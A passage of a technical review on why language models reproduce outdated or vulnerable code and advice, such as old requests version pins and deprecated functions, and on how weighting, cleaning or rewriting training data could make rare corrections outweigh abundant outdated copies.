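# How training can make rare safety corrections outweigh abundant outdated examples

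## What a correction is and how a model learns from conflicting copies

Large language models learn to write code and answer questions about it from text published over decades. When someone finds a security flaw in a library, its maintainers release a fix, but the old code stays online in far more copies than the notice calling it unsafe. A model trained on all of this text often reproduces the old code. Researchers have proposed several ways to make models follow the few correct documents instead. Some change the training data, some change the training process or the finished model, and one changes only what the model reads when it answers a question.

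A flaw in the Python library requests is a small example of the problem. Programs use requests to fetch web pages and call online services, and by default it checks each site's certificate, the digital proof of the site's identity. A programmer can turn the check off for one request by writing `verify=False`. A security advisory disclosed the flaw on 20 May 2024. According to OSV's *CVE-2024-35195* (2024), an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source software, if the first request of a session skipped the check, later requests to the same host skipped it too, even if the programmer had turned it back on. The maintainers fixed the flaw in release 2.32.0 and told users to move to that release or a later one, in advisory text that CIRCL's *GHSA-9wx4-h78v-vm56* (2024) reproduces.

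Projects often carry a version pin, a line such as `requests==2.31.0` that names the exact release to install. These pins stayed in old repositories, tutorials and forum answers after the advisory came out, and language models copy them. In *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models 1,000 programming questions from Stack Overflow and told them to write a version number beside every library the code imported. For requests, 75% of those numbers were 2.31.0, although the library has more than fifty releases. They hypothesize that this is because an older release has had years to accumulate in documentation and dependency files, but they did not count the files in anyone's training data.

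The advisory is a correction, meaning a document or code change that identifies an earlier fact or practice as unsafe or wrong and usually gives its replacement. A file that still pins 2.31.0 is an outdated copy, meaning a training document that still shows what the correction replaced. CVE-2024-35195 is the flaw's number in CVE, the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. OSV rates the flaw as medium severity and places it under CWE-670, a category for faulty control flow in CWE, a separate catalogue of weakness types.

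The same fix also led the maintainers to deprecate a function, `get_connection`, a day after the advisory (NewReleases, *pypi requests 2.32.2*, 2024). Deprecating a function means advising against its use, usually with a plan to remove it. The maintainers asked developers who had written custom connection code to switch to a new function. One repair thus produced two kinds of correction, and the advice about which release to install has since changed too. PyPI's *Requests*, the library's page on the index from which Python programmers install packages, marks a release as withdrawn because it conflicted with the fix for this flaw. In June 2025, release 2.32.4 fixed a different flaw that let a crafted web address retrieve stored credentials for the wrong host (NewReleases, *pypi requests 2.32.4*, 2025). A training document that recommends exactly 2.32.0 is therefore outdated too.

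### Why counts matter

A model gets most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which it learns to predict text from a very large corpus. The text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in the text, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and training adjusts its weights, the numbers inside it, to make the actual next token more probable. Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Open Problems and a Hypothetical Path Forward in LLM Knowledge Paradigms*, write the quantity to maximise as the sum of $\log P(x_i \mid x_{<i})$ over all tokens, where $x_{<i}$ is everything before token $i$. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples.

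That sum has no term for whether a text is true or when it was written. If the corpus contains several answers to one question, pretraining raises the probability of all of them, and Ye and colleagues point out that it typically does so without information about each answer's source or date. The finished model may then pick at random among answers of similar probability, or give the most frequent one.

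A short calculation shows how lopsided this gets. Suppose that a context, say the characters `requests==`, occurs in the corpus with the outdated answer after it $n$ times and with the corrected answer after it $m$ times. Suppose also that the training pipeline multiplies the loss on each corrected occurrence by a weight $w$. (Repeating each correction $w$ times would have the same effect on the sum.) If the model gives the corrected answer probability $p$ and the outdated one $1-p$, the total loss on this context is

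$$L(p) = -\,wm\log p \;-\; n\log(1-p).$$

The loss is smallest where its derivative is zero, which happens when $wm/p = n/(1-p)$. Solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{wm}{wm+n}.$$

Suppose there are $n = 1{,}000{,}000$ outdated copies and $m = 50$ corrections, which are round numbers for illustration, not a count of files that pin requests. With no extra weight, $p$ is 50 in 1,000,050, or about 0.005%, so a model sampling from its own probabilities would give the corrected answer about once in 20,000 tries. The two answers are equally likely at $w = 20{,}000$. Giving the corrected answer a 95% probability requires odds of 19 to 1 in its favour, which takes $w = 380{,}000$.

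Only the ratio $wm/n$ matters, so in theory deleting outdated copies works as well as weighting corrections. Modest measures of either kind achieve very little. Even a weight of 100 raises the probability of the corrected answer to only about half a percent. Many applications always take the model's most probable answer, so a user may see no change until the weight passes 20,000, when the output switches entirely to the corrected answer. If the weight comes from repeating the corrections, the 50 documents then take up as much of the corpus as a million documents would.

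How well do real models follow the formula? Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small transformers from scratch on mathematics problems that appeared with both correct and incorrect solutions. With $K$ wrong solutions for each right one, pure frequency matching predicts that the right one gets a share of $1/(K+1)$ of the probability. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters did better than that:

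| Wrong solutions per correct one | Share predicted from counts | Share measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 56.3% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 44.9% |
| 4 | 20% | 36.1% |

The advantage vanished when the wrong solutions all followed the same false rule. With equal numbers of correct and false solutions, the correct one won 48.8% of head-to-head comparisons, though it came out slightly ahead in a single-rule corpus that was built differently. When false solutions outnumbered correct ones 60 to 40, the false solution won 72% of comparisons, and at 80 to 20 it won 90%.

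Stale code is more like the consistent rule than like random error. A million files that pin 2.31.0 all contain the same string, so the correction competes with a single repeated answer rather than many different ones. The models in these experiments were tiny by current standards and were trained on arithmetic and algebra, which are very different from dependency files, but the result gives no reason to expect that training will favour a correction merely because it is right.

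### Where the formula misleads

The calculation assumes that both answers follow the same context, but advisories and ordinary code rarely share one. The requests advisory is mostly prose about sessions and certificates. It contains the string `requests>=2.32.0`, which resembles a line in a dependency file, but the advisory may have little influence when a model completes `requests==` inside such a file. The 50 corrections might therefore contribute far less than 50 to $m$. They could also contribute more, because a neural network uses the same weights for all contexts and what it learns from prose can carry over into code. The formula has no term for how much learning carries over between contexts, which is probably the largest unknown in the calculation.

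The weight $w$ matters in the formula because the two answers compete for the same probability, so the model cannot satisfy both. A network that can tell its training examples apart can fit all of them, whatever their weights, and the weights then stop mattering. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2018) first reported that in networks trained without regularisation (constraints that keep a network from fitting its data too closely), the effect of weighting some examples more than others diminished as training went on. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) developed a theory of why, and a small replication on image classifiers, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), found the same decline.

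A language model trained on a heavily weighted advisory might learn to recite advisories perfectly but still pin 2.31.0 in code, because the surrounding text makes the two settings easy to tell apart. It is unclear how much this worry applies, since the fading appears over many passes through the same data, and a pretraining run usually makes only one or a few passes over most of its text.

Besides how often a claim appears, the way it is written affects what a model learns. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, found that when documents conflict, models learn faster from formal text with few spelling errors and more often give its version of the facts. That should help advisories, which tend to be formal. Even when nothing contradicts a fact, its frequency doesn't fully predict whether a model learns it. *LMEnt* (2025), which traces a model's knowledge back to mentions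 in its pretraining data, reports that a one-billion-parameter model recalled frequent facts better overall, yet forgot some with more than a thousand mentions and learned some with ten or fewer.

### Four ways a correction can fail

When a model writes `requests==2.31.0`, we can't tell from the output alone what went wrong. There are at least four possible causes, and a fix for one may not help with another.

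A correction may come after a model's knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. Of the ten models that Wang and colleagues tested, Kimi-K2.5 has a cutoff of April 2024, a month before the requests advisory, so reweighting its training data could not have helped. (Its developer has not published a cutoff, so this date comes from asking the model.) The time since the cutoff is short when the newest models are released, but it grows for as long as people use them. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* gives a release date of 1 September 2026 and a reliable cutoff of June 2026, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a cutoff of 30 April 2026. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists the same June 2026 cutoff for the successor, Claude Fable 5.2. Still, late corrections account for a minority of the bad version numbers. Of the CVEs that applied to the releases each model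 chose, between 72% and 91% were public before that model's cutoff.

A correction can also be in the training data but have too little effect on the model to be usable. This is to be expected when a document appears only a few dozen times among trillions of tokens, and the obvious remedy is to train on the correction more often, preferably in varied wording. But a wrong answer is weak evidence that the model has lost the correction entirely. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes an experiment that trained a model on facts one after another, then identified those it could no longer answer questions about. After training on repeated statements, these "forgotten" facts still kept about 69% of the rise in log-probability from their original training. Most of the wrong answers gave the fact the model had been trained on last. Training on varied examples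 left only three forgotten facts.

In a related but different failure, the model has retained the correction but still favours the older answer. Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, using four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and 8,746 changes of office, such as a new head of state or chief executive. They counted a conflict only when a model favoured the old office-holder if the question had no date and the new one if it did ("As of 2024, who..."). Putting a date at the start of the prompt produced the newer answer in 61–81% of these conflicts. Adding more copies of the correction is therefore not the only remedy in such cases, because a cue can bring out what the model already knows.

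However, only a small part of the outdated answers met the full definition of a conflict. The four models favoured the outdated name in about 53% of all records, but conflicts made up only 4–10% of the records on which a model could demonstrably produce the newer name. The researchers also could not build a detector that reliably identified conflicts, so a developer cannot yet automatically sort wrong answers into "missing" and "outvoted". The researchers did not test whether models treat version numbers the way they treat the names of office-holders.

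The remaining failure is that a model may be able to state and even explain a correction but still not apply it when writing code. *SPLASH* (Rahman, Akil and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to hash a user's password, that is, store it in scrambled form. The model uses plain SHA-256 without a salt, the random value that makes stolen hashes harder to crack, and the code passes its functional tests. Capable models that write this code can identify the flaw when asked to review it.

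In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) measured the gap. They gave models 89 of their own programs, each with a flaw that a mathematical solver had proved exploitable, and the models recognised 70 of them as vulnerable. Blain and Noiseux founded the company whose analysis tool they used, and the models they tested are older. All 89 programs were flawed, so a model that calls everything vulnerable would have scored perfectly. Even so, it is hard to explain the insecure code as plain ignorance. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) mentions a model that wrote insecure code and added the comment "This is HIGHLY insecure in a real application!"

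Giving a model the missing knowledge only partly solves the problem. In *From Retrieved Evidence to Security Outcomes* (2026), a study of Java code that uses security functions, models made far fewer mistakes when given relevant documentation, but still made some. One task can require several decisions that aren't specified in the request, such as the salt, the number of hashing rounds and how to handle the secret, and getting any one of them wrong leaves the program unsafe.

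### Seven answers

The proposed remedies differ in which of these failures they address.

- Weighting the corrections raises $w$, either by repeating them or by multiplying their part of the training loss.
- Cleaning the corpus lowers $n$: the pipeline removes or rewrites outdated copies, and deduplication strips out identical and nearly identical ones.
- Labelling sources, or metadata conditioning, places facts about a document, such as its web address, before its text during training, so that the model can learn which answers go with which kind of source.
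- Training on new text last leaves the corpus as large as before and changes the order, so that the final updates to the weights come from recent documents.
- Editing the finished model changes a small part of its weights to give a new answer to a specific question, while the related technique of unlearning trains it to stop producing the old one.
- Training for secure code in general is aimed at knowledge that a model has and does not apply, and it does not need a separate correction for every flaw.
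- Looking facts up, or retrieval, finds current documents when someone asks a question and places them in the model's input, which makes it the one remedy that reaches past the cutoff without any further change to the weights.

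## How often models repeat outdated or unsafe code

Outdated version numbers are the easiest kind of outdated answer to count, because public databases list each release's date and known flaws. In May 2026, Wang and colleagues used this information to build PinTrace, the benchmark that the `requests==2.31.0` example comes from. It contains 1,000 Stack Overflow questions from 2020 to 2025, three quarters of them from the first three years. The questions cover 267 Python libraries, each with at least one recorded flaw in its history.

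The ten models answered every question twice, once with version numbers beside the imports and once with a separate `requirements.txt`, the file that lists a project's dependencies for Python's installer. The prompt asked for versions both times.

How often models gave a version number depended heavily on where they wrote it. GPT-5.4 gave a version for 95% of library references when it wrote them beside imports, but for only 6% in the requirements file. Eight of the other nine models also gave versions less often in the file. If the file lists no version, the installer normally fetches the newest release, so developers who ask for a requirements file may never see the old version number that the model would otherwise have written.

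Wang and colleagues report that when models specified versions beside the imports, 36.70% to 55.70% of tasks, depending on the model, involved a release with a known CVE. About 63–75% of the vulnerable versions were rated high or critical in severity. The median version each model chose came out 9 to 31 months before that model's knowledge cutoff.

A known CVE in a library doesn't mean that an attacker can exploit the program, which may never call the flawed code. Wang and colleagues describe their measure as an upper bound on exploitability. The measure is also strict, because choosing a newer release in the same major series would rarely have avoided a flag. For 95% of the vulnerable library and version pairs, they found no release in that series without a CVE.

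Old library versions also break programs. The researchers ran the models on BigCodeBench, a set of Python tasks with automatic tests. For nine of the ten models, most programs that listed library versions beside the imports failed before any test ran, typically because the libraries would not install. Python 3.12 removed `distutils`, a module that many older packages need during installation. With the versions that DeepSeek-V3.2 chose, 91% of tasks passed the installation and type checks under Python 3.10, but only 34% did under Python 3.12.

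### Versions that no model wrote

The entry for Django 6.0.1, a version of a popular web framework, looks wrong. It is listed as the most common vulnerable release, with 400 occurrences across all ten models. But Django 6.0 came out in December 2025, after the cutoff of nine of the ten. One of those nine, GPT-5.4, has an August 2025 cutoff, and according to the same paper, its output never included a release newer than its cutoff.

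When a model gave no version for a library, Wang and colleagues filled in the newest release available in February 2026, then checked it for CVEs along with the versions the model had written. GPT-5.4's Django 6.0.1 must have come from this step, and so must many of the other post-cutoff releases. The post-cutoff release that the most models wrote themselves was numpy 2.2.5, and only six did so. When models chose a Django version themselves, they usually chose 4.2.0. Flask 3.1.2, another of the most common "vulnerable" releases, dates from August 2025 and was probably also filled in by the researchers.

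How far does this inflate the headline figures? The published counts allow a worst-case estimate. GPT-5.4 left about 115 library references without a version. Suppose that each of these was in a different task and was the only reason for flagging it. That would still leave 347 of the 462 flagged tasks with a vulnerable release that GPT-5.4 wrote itself. The same subtraction gives a lower bound for four other models:

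| Model | References with a version | Tasks flagged | Tasks flagged for a version the model wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2% | 46.2% | at least 34.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 94.2% | 50.4% | at least 36.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.3% | 50.7% | at least 31.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 91.2% | 52.1% | at least 29.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.4% | 50.5% | at least 17.7% |

For the remaining five models, the unpinned references outnumber the flagged tasks, so the subtraction gives no bound. These five include the models at both ends of the headline range, Qwen3-30B (36.70%) and Kimi-K2.5 (55.70%), which gave a version for 27% and 72% of references, respectively. The range therefore doesn't measure how often models write vulnerable version numbers. The basic finding still holds, because two of the models did so in at least a third of tasks.

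The requirements-file results are less reliable. GPT-5.4 specified only about 176 versions across all 1,000 tasks in that format, yet 281 tasks were flagged. At least 105 of those tasks must have been flagged solely because of a release that the model never specified.

The 9-to-31-month lag appears reliable, because it uses only versions that models wrote. The 72–91% share of CVEs that were public before each model's cutoff is probably too low, if anything, because the filled-in releases mostly add CVEs from after the cutoff. Those releases were still the newest in February 2026, so their flaws tend to be recent.

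Models seem to produce most of these bad version numbers because the corrections in their training data had too little effect. When Wang and colleagues told the models to avoid versions with known CVEs, the share of vulnerable versions hardly fell for any model, and for Claude Sonnet 4.6 it rose. The instruction should have helped more if the models had firmly learned which versions the advisories covered and were merely failing to use that knowledge.

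### Coding agents that can check

The PinTrace models answered without tools, but Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (November 2026), in *YUL*, tested coding agents, models that can edit a project's files and run commands. The agents attempted 60 tasks three times each, with ten tasks for each of six package systems. Each task asked for a feature without mentioning any library. The researchers called a version stale if the agent's declaration would not fetch the latest release as of 2 October 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 declared a stale version in 29% of the runs that counted, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 39%.

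One of the six systems, GitHub Actions, raises those averages considerably. This service runs a project's tests and other routine jobs. It has no command for adding a dependency, so the agents wrote the version from memory, and it was stale in all 60 of their runs. For example, they would write `actions/checkout@v4` when the latest release was v7.0.1. On PyPI and its JavaScript counterpart, npm, neither agent ever used a stale version, mostly because they used installation commands that find the latest release automatically. Without GitHub Actions, the rates fall to 10% for Opus and 22% for DeepSeek.

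Maven, a package system for Java, falls in between because agents can look up a version there, but doing so takes extra effort. Opus queried the online index in 24 of 30 runs and used an outdated version in 6. DeepSeek queried it in 14, mostly for a single framework, and used an outdated version in 19.

Recent models still write old versions from memory, but tools often keep those versions out of the finished project. Stale versions are a much broader category than vulnerable ones, because an old release may have no known flaw. Some of the old versions were also deliberate, as when both agents chose old Kotlin releases for a project that had to run on Java 7.

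Agents seem to choose vulnerable versions far less often in real projects than PinTrace might suggest. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) examined 117,062 dependency changes that agents and people proposed in software repositories. Agents selected a version with an already known vulnerability 2.46% of the time. The closest figure in PinTrace is that 33% to 46% of the versions models write beside imports have a CVE.

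Several differences in method raise PinTrace's rate relative to the 2.46%. PinTrace includes only libraries with a recorded flaw, its prompt requires a version number, and it counts every flaw known by February 2026, including those disclosed only after the release came out. The 2.46% is a better guide to what agents put into projects, while PinTrace better reflects what a model has stored in its weights, which most of the proposed remedies try to change.

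### Deprecated functions

Recent papers cite old figures for the overall rate at which models use deprecated functions. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study that found rates of 25–38% across eight Python libraries. *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) quotes 37.4% for GPT-3.5, a model now several generations out of date. One of its examples is `torch.svd`, a function in the machine-learning library PyTorch, whose maintainers want programmers to call `torch.linalg.svd` instead.

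*What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (Liu, He and colleagues, September 2026) gives newer benchmark evidence, but only for three small code models, of 1.3 to 3 billion parameters. For 145 deprecated functions with known replacements, the researchers collected code from public repositories that used the replacement, and had each model complete every snippet five times. Depending on the model, 76 to 81 of the deprecated functions appeared at least once. That is more than half, but it is a share of functions rather than calls, so it can't show whether the 37.4% has gone up or down.

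In one context, the program had to check whether an object was close to its goal. Of the five completions, one used the deprecated `torch.norm`, one used its replacement, and three used other functions. Because the model produced the replacement, it had clearly learned the new name. This is the third kind of failure, in which the model has retained the correction but still sometimes gives the older answer.

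For other functions, models give the old name every time. Lin and colleagues turned off random sampling and kept only prompts for which a model gave the deprecated function in all three attempts. These prompts covered more than 70 functions. In some cases the model may never have seen the correction, because maintainers deprecated some of the 145 functions on the list after some of the models' training cutoffs.

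Models sometimes use an outdated function even when the prompt tells them it has changed. Ashik and colleagues collected 270 library changes from after December 2023 and gave 11 models a short description of each one, such as that SciPy had removed `scipy.histogram` and users should call `numpy.histogram`. With only this description, the models adopted the change in about 75% of answers. Of the failures to adopt a change, 16% used the old function and 42%, the largest group, left out the function in question. If those proportions hold for prompts with only the description, about one answer in 25 used the old function.

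The models in that test included CodeLlama and GPT-4o-mini, which were already old when the paper appeared. Nobody seems to have published a comparable rate for the leading models of late 2026. The results from GitHub Actions suggest that these newer models still recall outdated version numbers, but they may do better with function names.

### A vulnerable web server

All the cases so far involve a name or number that a newer one has replaced. In *Eradicating the Unseen*, Akhoundali, Rietveld and colleagues (2025) studied code that was unsafe from the beginning, a short file server for Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside a browser. The server joins the path from a requested web address to the name of its own folder and sends back the file it finds there. Someone who requests `../../etc/passwd` can read a system file outside that folder, a flaw called path traversal, or CWE-22.

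The oldest copy that the researchers found dates from 2010, and they confirmed that 1,756 projects on GitHub were exploitable by attacking them. A developer commented on the original code in 2012 that it was vulnerable. Others repeated the warning in 2014 and 2018, but both times somebody replied that the code was safe. They probably thought so because browsers and the command-line tool `curl` remove the `../` from an address before sending it, so an ordinary test shows nothing wrong. A language model that trains on such a page learns from both the warning and the denial, which a simple count of corrections against outdated copies would miss.

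To see whether chatbots had picked up the pattern, the researchers asked for a file server that used no outside libraries. They ran each prompt ten times per chatbot, 80 times in all, and attacked the resulting servers:

| Request | Vulnerable answers |
|---|---|
| Write a file server | 76 of 80 |
| Follow-up: make that code secure | 42 of 80 |
| Write a secure file server | 56 of 80 |

The chatbots included GPT-3.5 and several modes of Microsoft's Copilot, and every answer was an attempt at the same small program, so the 95% in the first row is a poor estimate of how often current models write vulnerable code in general.

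The differences between the rows are more useful, because the chatbots had the same training in all three. The follow-up request cut the number of vulnerable answers by 34. In those cases the chatbot could produce the fix but had not applied it, which is the fourth kind of failure. The 42 answers that stayed vulnerable are harder to classify, because the chatbot may not have learned the correction well enough, or the familiar pattern may have outweighed it.

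Asking for a repair also worked better than asking for secure code at the start, which fits Blain and Noiseux's finding that models recognise most of the flaws in their own programs on review. By contrast, a reminder about security barely changed version numbers. A plausible explanation is that a model can notice a missing check by inspecting a file server's code, but has to remember the advisory to know that release `2.31.0` has a flaw.

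### Medical verdicts that changed

Outdated answers are also a concern in medicine. *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) found 512 questions on which the verdict had changed in systematic reviews from Cochrane, which combines the results of medical studies and updates its conclusions as evidence arrives. For example, a 2011 review of whether long-term antibiotics help to prevent repeated urinary tract infections in children called for better studies, while the 2019 review concluded that the drugs may reduce the risk, though perhaps only slightly.

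Eight models had to label each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough evidence. They chose the outdated label in 32.0% to 40.6% of their answers. A model guessing at random among the three labels would choose the outdated one a third of the time. The two lowest models, OLMo 2 and Llama 3.3, were slightly below that rate, and the highest, DeepSeek-V3, was about seven points above it.

Vladika and colleagues also scored the same models against the old verdicts and then against the new ones, with similarly mixed results. Six of the eight matched the old verdicts better, mostly by small margins, but Llama 3.3 matched the new ones better by a wider margin than any of those six. The most common change in verdict was from "not enough evidence" to a definite answer, so an outdated response would often have been too cautious rather than harmful advice.

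Their full set of 16,501 questions provides better evidence of a bias towards older knowledge. Average scores for every year after 2016 were lower than for any earlier year. The models' cutoffs were in 2023, so late corrections can explain the drop at the end but not the one that began several years before. The researchers also read many of the wrong answers and found that models often cited reviews more than a decade old. This suggests that newer reviews had too little effect or that older ones outweighed them, but the experiment could not show which.

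### Do training counts explain the old answers?

Wang and colleagues' hypothesis that training counts favour older releases assumes both that older answers appear more often in the training data and that models are more likely to give answers that appear more often.

The release dates in PinTrace fit the view that a model's choice of version depends more on how often each version appears in the training data than on how recent it is. Kimi-K2.5 has a cutoff of April 2024, and the median version it chose came out in July 2023. Qwen3.5-397B has a cutoff 21 months later, but its median version came out in June 2023. If recency were decisive, Qwen3.5-397B should have chosen much newer releases. The similar dates make sense if counts are decisive, because a later snapshot of the web still contains most of the old files.

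However, other causes would produce the same pattern. Most of the questions date from 2020–2022, and a model might choose versions that match the style of the code in the question. Developers also train models on text that earlier models wrote, which could pass the same version numbers from one model to the next. Wang and colleagues didn't test either possibility. The models also can't be copying every number from their training data, because six of them wrote numpy 2.2.5, which came out after their cutoffs, and about 11% of the version strings beside imports match no published release.

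The medical study is the only one of these to look inside a training corpus. Vladika and colleagues searched Dolma, the public dataset behind OLMo 2, for the title of each Cochrane review and found that counts fall almost steadily from older reviews to newer ones. This supports the first step but fits the second less well, because OLMo 2 gave the outdated verdict less often than any other model tested and matched the new verdicts slightly better than the old.

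This doesn't refute the explanation, since a title can appear without any mention of the verdict and the researchers did not compare counts and answers question by question. But it limits the evidence for the second step to controlled experiments such as Krestnikov's, which used models far smaller than these. A direct test for software would be to count how often `requests==2.31.0` and its successors occur in an open corpus, then check which versions a model trained on that corpus writes.

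## The case for giving corrections more weight

Every language model developer already chooses mixing ratios, the shares of training data that come from each source. Web pages make up more than 95% of the pretraining tokens of OLMo 2, an openly documented family of models, and Wikipedia makes up less than 0.1%, as Gu, Lyu and colleagues note in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025). A developer who thinks security advisories matter could raise their share.

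Giving corrections more weight has two advantages over cleaning the corpus. The developer only has to find the corrections, which public databases already list by library and release, rather than the million scattered files that contradict them. The old code also stays in the corpus, so the model can still learn to read and maintain it.

A developer can add the weight by repeating documents, multiplying their loss or rewriting them, with different effects. Repetition spreads the same text over the whole training run. Each copy causes a small update to the model, and the updates shrink as the model learns to predict the text. Multiplying the loss enlarges the update from a single copy. This adds no tokens, but a weight in the hundreds of thousands would make that document outweigh everything else in its training step. Training pipelines usually cap the size of an update, which would cancel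 most of the effect of such a large weight.

Rewriting turns the correction into many different texts, such as a tutorial, a forum answer or a dependency file. It uses as many tokens as repetition, and someone has to generate the texts. But unlike the other two methods, it can put the corrected answer where the outdated one usually appears, for example right after `requests==`.

### The token budget

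With 50 corrections against a million outdated copies, the formula required a weight of 380,000 to give the corrected answer a 95% probability. If each correction is 1,000 tokens long, repeating all 50 of them 380,000 times takes 19 billion tokens. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) puts the ideal training corpus for a model of 530 billion parameters at about 11 trillion tokens. The corrections for a single flaw would take up 0.17% of that corpus, a larger share than Wikipedia has in OLMo 2. Correcting 6,947 flaws (an illustrative number) this way would take about 132 trillion tokens, twelve times the size of the corpus.

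More corrections would not reduce this total. To reach odds of 19 to 1, the weight has to be $w = 19n/m$, where $n$ is the number of outdated copies and $m$ the number of corrections. If each correction has $\ell$ tokens, the total is

$$w \cdot m \cdot \ell = 19\,n\,\ell,$$

and $m$ has cancelled out. With 10,000 different documents in place of 50, each would appear 1,900 times, but the bill would still be 19 billion tokens. Shorter corrections and fewer outdated copies do reduce it, and so does a lower target:

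| Change to the example | Tokens for one flaw | Tokens for 6,947 flaws |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19 billion | 132 trillion |
| Even odds instead of 95% | 1 billion | 6.9 trillion |
| Corrections of 50 tokens | 950 million | 6.6 trillion |
| 99% of outdated copies removed | 190 million | 1.3 trillion |
| Short corrections and 99% removed | 9.5 million | 66 billion |

Weighting alone looks unworkable at this scale. If the developer devoted a tenth of the 11 trillion tokens to the original 1,000-token corrections, each would appear about 3,200 times, but the corrected answer would still have a probability of only 14%. Weighting combined with compact rewriting and some cleaning uses less than 1% of the corpus.

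### How far repetition goes

The budget assumes that the thousandth copy of a document does as much as the first. Muennighoff and colleagues tested a version of this assumption in about 400 training runs, by repeating a whole dataset and measuring how well the model predicted new text. Up to four passes were nearly as good as new data. A model with 8.7 billion parameters ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than if all its text had been new. After about 16 passes, further repetition added very little. They summarise this with a formula for how much new data the repeated data is worth:

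$$D' = U + U R^{*}\left(1 - e^{-R/R^{*}}\right).$$

Here $U$ is the number of distinct tokens, $R$ is the number of passes after the first, and $R^{*}$ is a constant estimated at about 15. However large $R$ gets, $D'$ never exceeds about $16U$. If this carried over to the 50 corrections, repeating them without limit would be equivalent to having at most about 800 different documents.

The limit may not carry over exactly, because it concerns what repeated text contributes to predicting other text. A model can memorise a document it has seen thousands of times, but the limit suggests the extra copies will do little to help it predict anything else, such as the version number in a dependency file.

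Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, found that repeated text loses value sooner. They worked out how much new text would have improved a model as much as the repeats did. A second pass was worth 87–102% as much as new text. On average, repeated tokens fell to half the value of new ones after four or five passes in ordinary training budgets, and after about ten in very long runs. Code could be repeated fewer times than prose before results got worse. When the amount of data grew with the model, results were best after about four passes over web text and about three over code from GitHub. Twelve passes over the code left models worse than one pass did. Showing the same portion many times in a row did far more damage than spacing the repeats out.

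Upweighting corrections means repeating a small part of the corpus while the rest stays new. *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022) was an early controlled study of this situation, and Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues updated it in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026). They drew 10% of the training tokens from a small pool of documents and varied the size of the pool, so that each document appeared up to 20,000 times.

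Repetition did the most damage at intermediate numbers of repeats. For a model with 344 million parameters, the worst case was repeating a pool of about 4.5 million tokens roughly 150 times. That run did no better than one with no repetition and two thirds of the computing power. Repeating a tiny pool far more often usually did less harm. For larger models, the damage peaked at fewer repeats, so a number that is safe for a small test model may not be safe for the full one. The experiment measured only general performance, not whether the models learned what the repeated documents said.

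### Whether a larger loss weight lasts

Loss weights don't require extra training tokens, but their effect can fade. Byrd and Lipton saw this in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, where they trained classifiers of images and sentence pairs with weights of up to 256 to 1. L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameter values, restored some of the effect, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not.

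Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) offer an explanation in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*. They trained a small network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with only 10. Without re-weighting, the network could tell the common digits apart by step 40 but needed until step 183 for the rare ones. With re-weighting, it learned all four at similar rates and had made balanced progress by step 70. In their mathematical model of this process, both versions eventually reach the same solution, and re-weighting changes only how soon the network learns each distinction.

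This somewhat supports giving corrections more weight, because a pretraining run may end before the weights stop having an effect. However, *Thumb on the Scale*, a 2025 paper on loss weighting, cites evidence that weights affect larger models less than smaller ones.

Modest extra weight may also have too little effect to notice. The Pile, a public training corpus, gives some of its sources more weight than others. *Interrogating LLM design under a fair learning doctrine* (2025) compared documents that a 6.9-billion-parameter model had trained on with held-out documents from the same sources. Measures of memorisation hardly differed between the two groups, whatever the source's weight.

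### Rewriting instead of repeating

Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, compared repetition with rewriting directly. They collected 36 research papers, legal opinions and medical case reports that were too recent for OLMo 2 to have seen. Another language model rewrote each one as a blog post, a textbook chapter and a set of questions and answers. Every version of the experiment used the same number of tokens about the documents. In a set-up close to real pretraining, a model with 7 billion parameters then scored as follows on multiple-choice questions:

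| Training text | Facts stated in the document | Conclusions that follow from it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3% | 41.3% |
| Original, repeated | 37.2% | 42.1% |
| Original and nine paraphrases | 37.5% | 41.7% |
| Original, paraphrases and rewrites | 40.3% | 49.2% |
| Rewrites only | 42.3% | 50.9% |

Paraphrasing added almost no benefit beyond repetition here, while changing the kind of document helped considerably. In the main experiments, the benefit was small at one billion parameters and grew with model size, up to 32 billion.

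However, the model trained only on rewrites gave the original's exact wording a lower probability than the model trained repeatedly on the original did. The model trained on a mixture of originals, paraphrases and rewrites gave it the highest probability. A correction about a release number depends on an exact string, so a developer would probably want to keep the original advisory among the rewrites.

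Rewriting also helps with ordinary web text. *Recycling the Web* (2025) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model scored 42.6% on MMLU, a broad exam, after training on the same selected pages eight times. Adding an equal amount of rewritten text and halving the repeats raised the score to 49.9%, while doubling the amount of original text raised it to 47.2%.

### Too rare to learn

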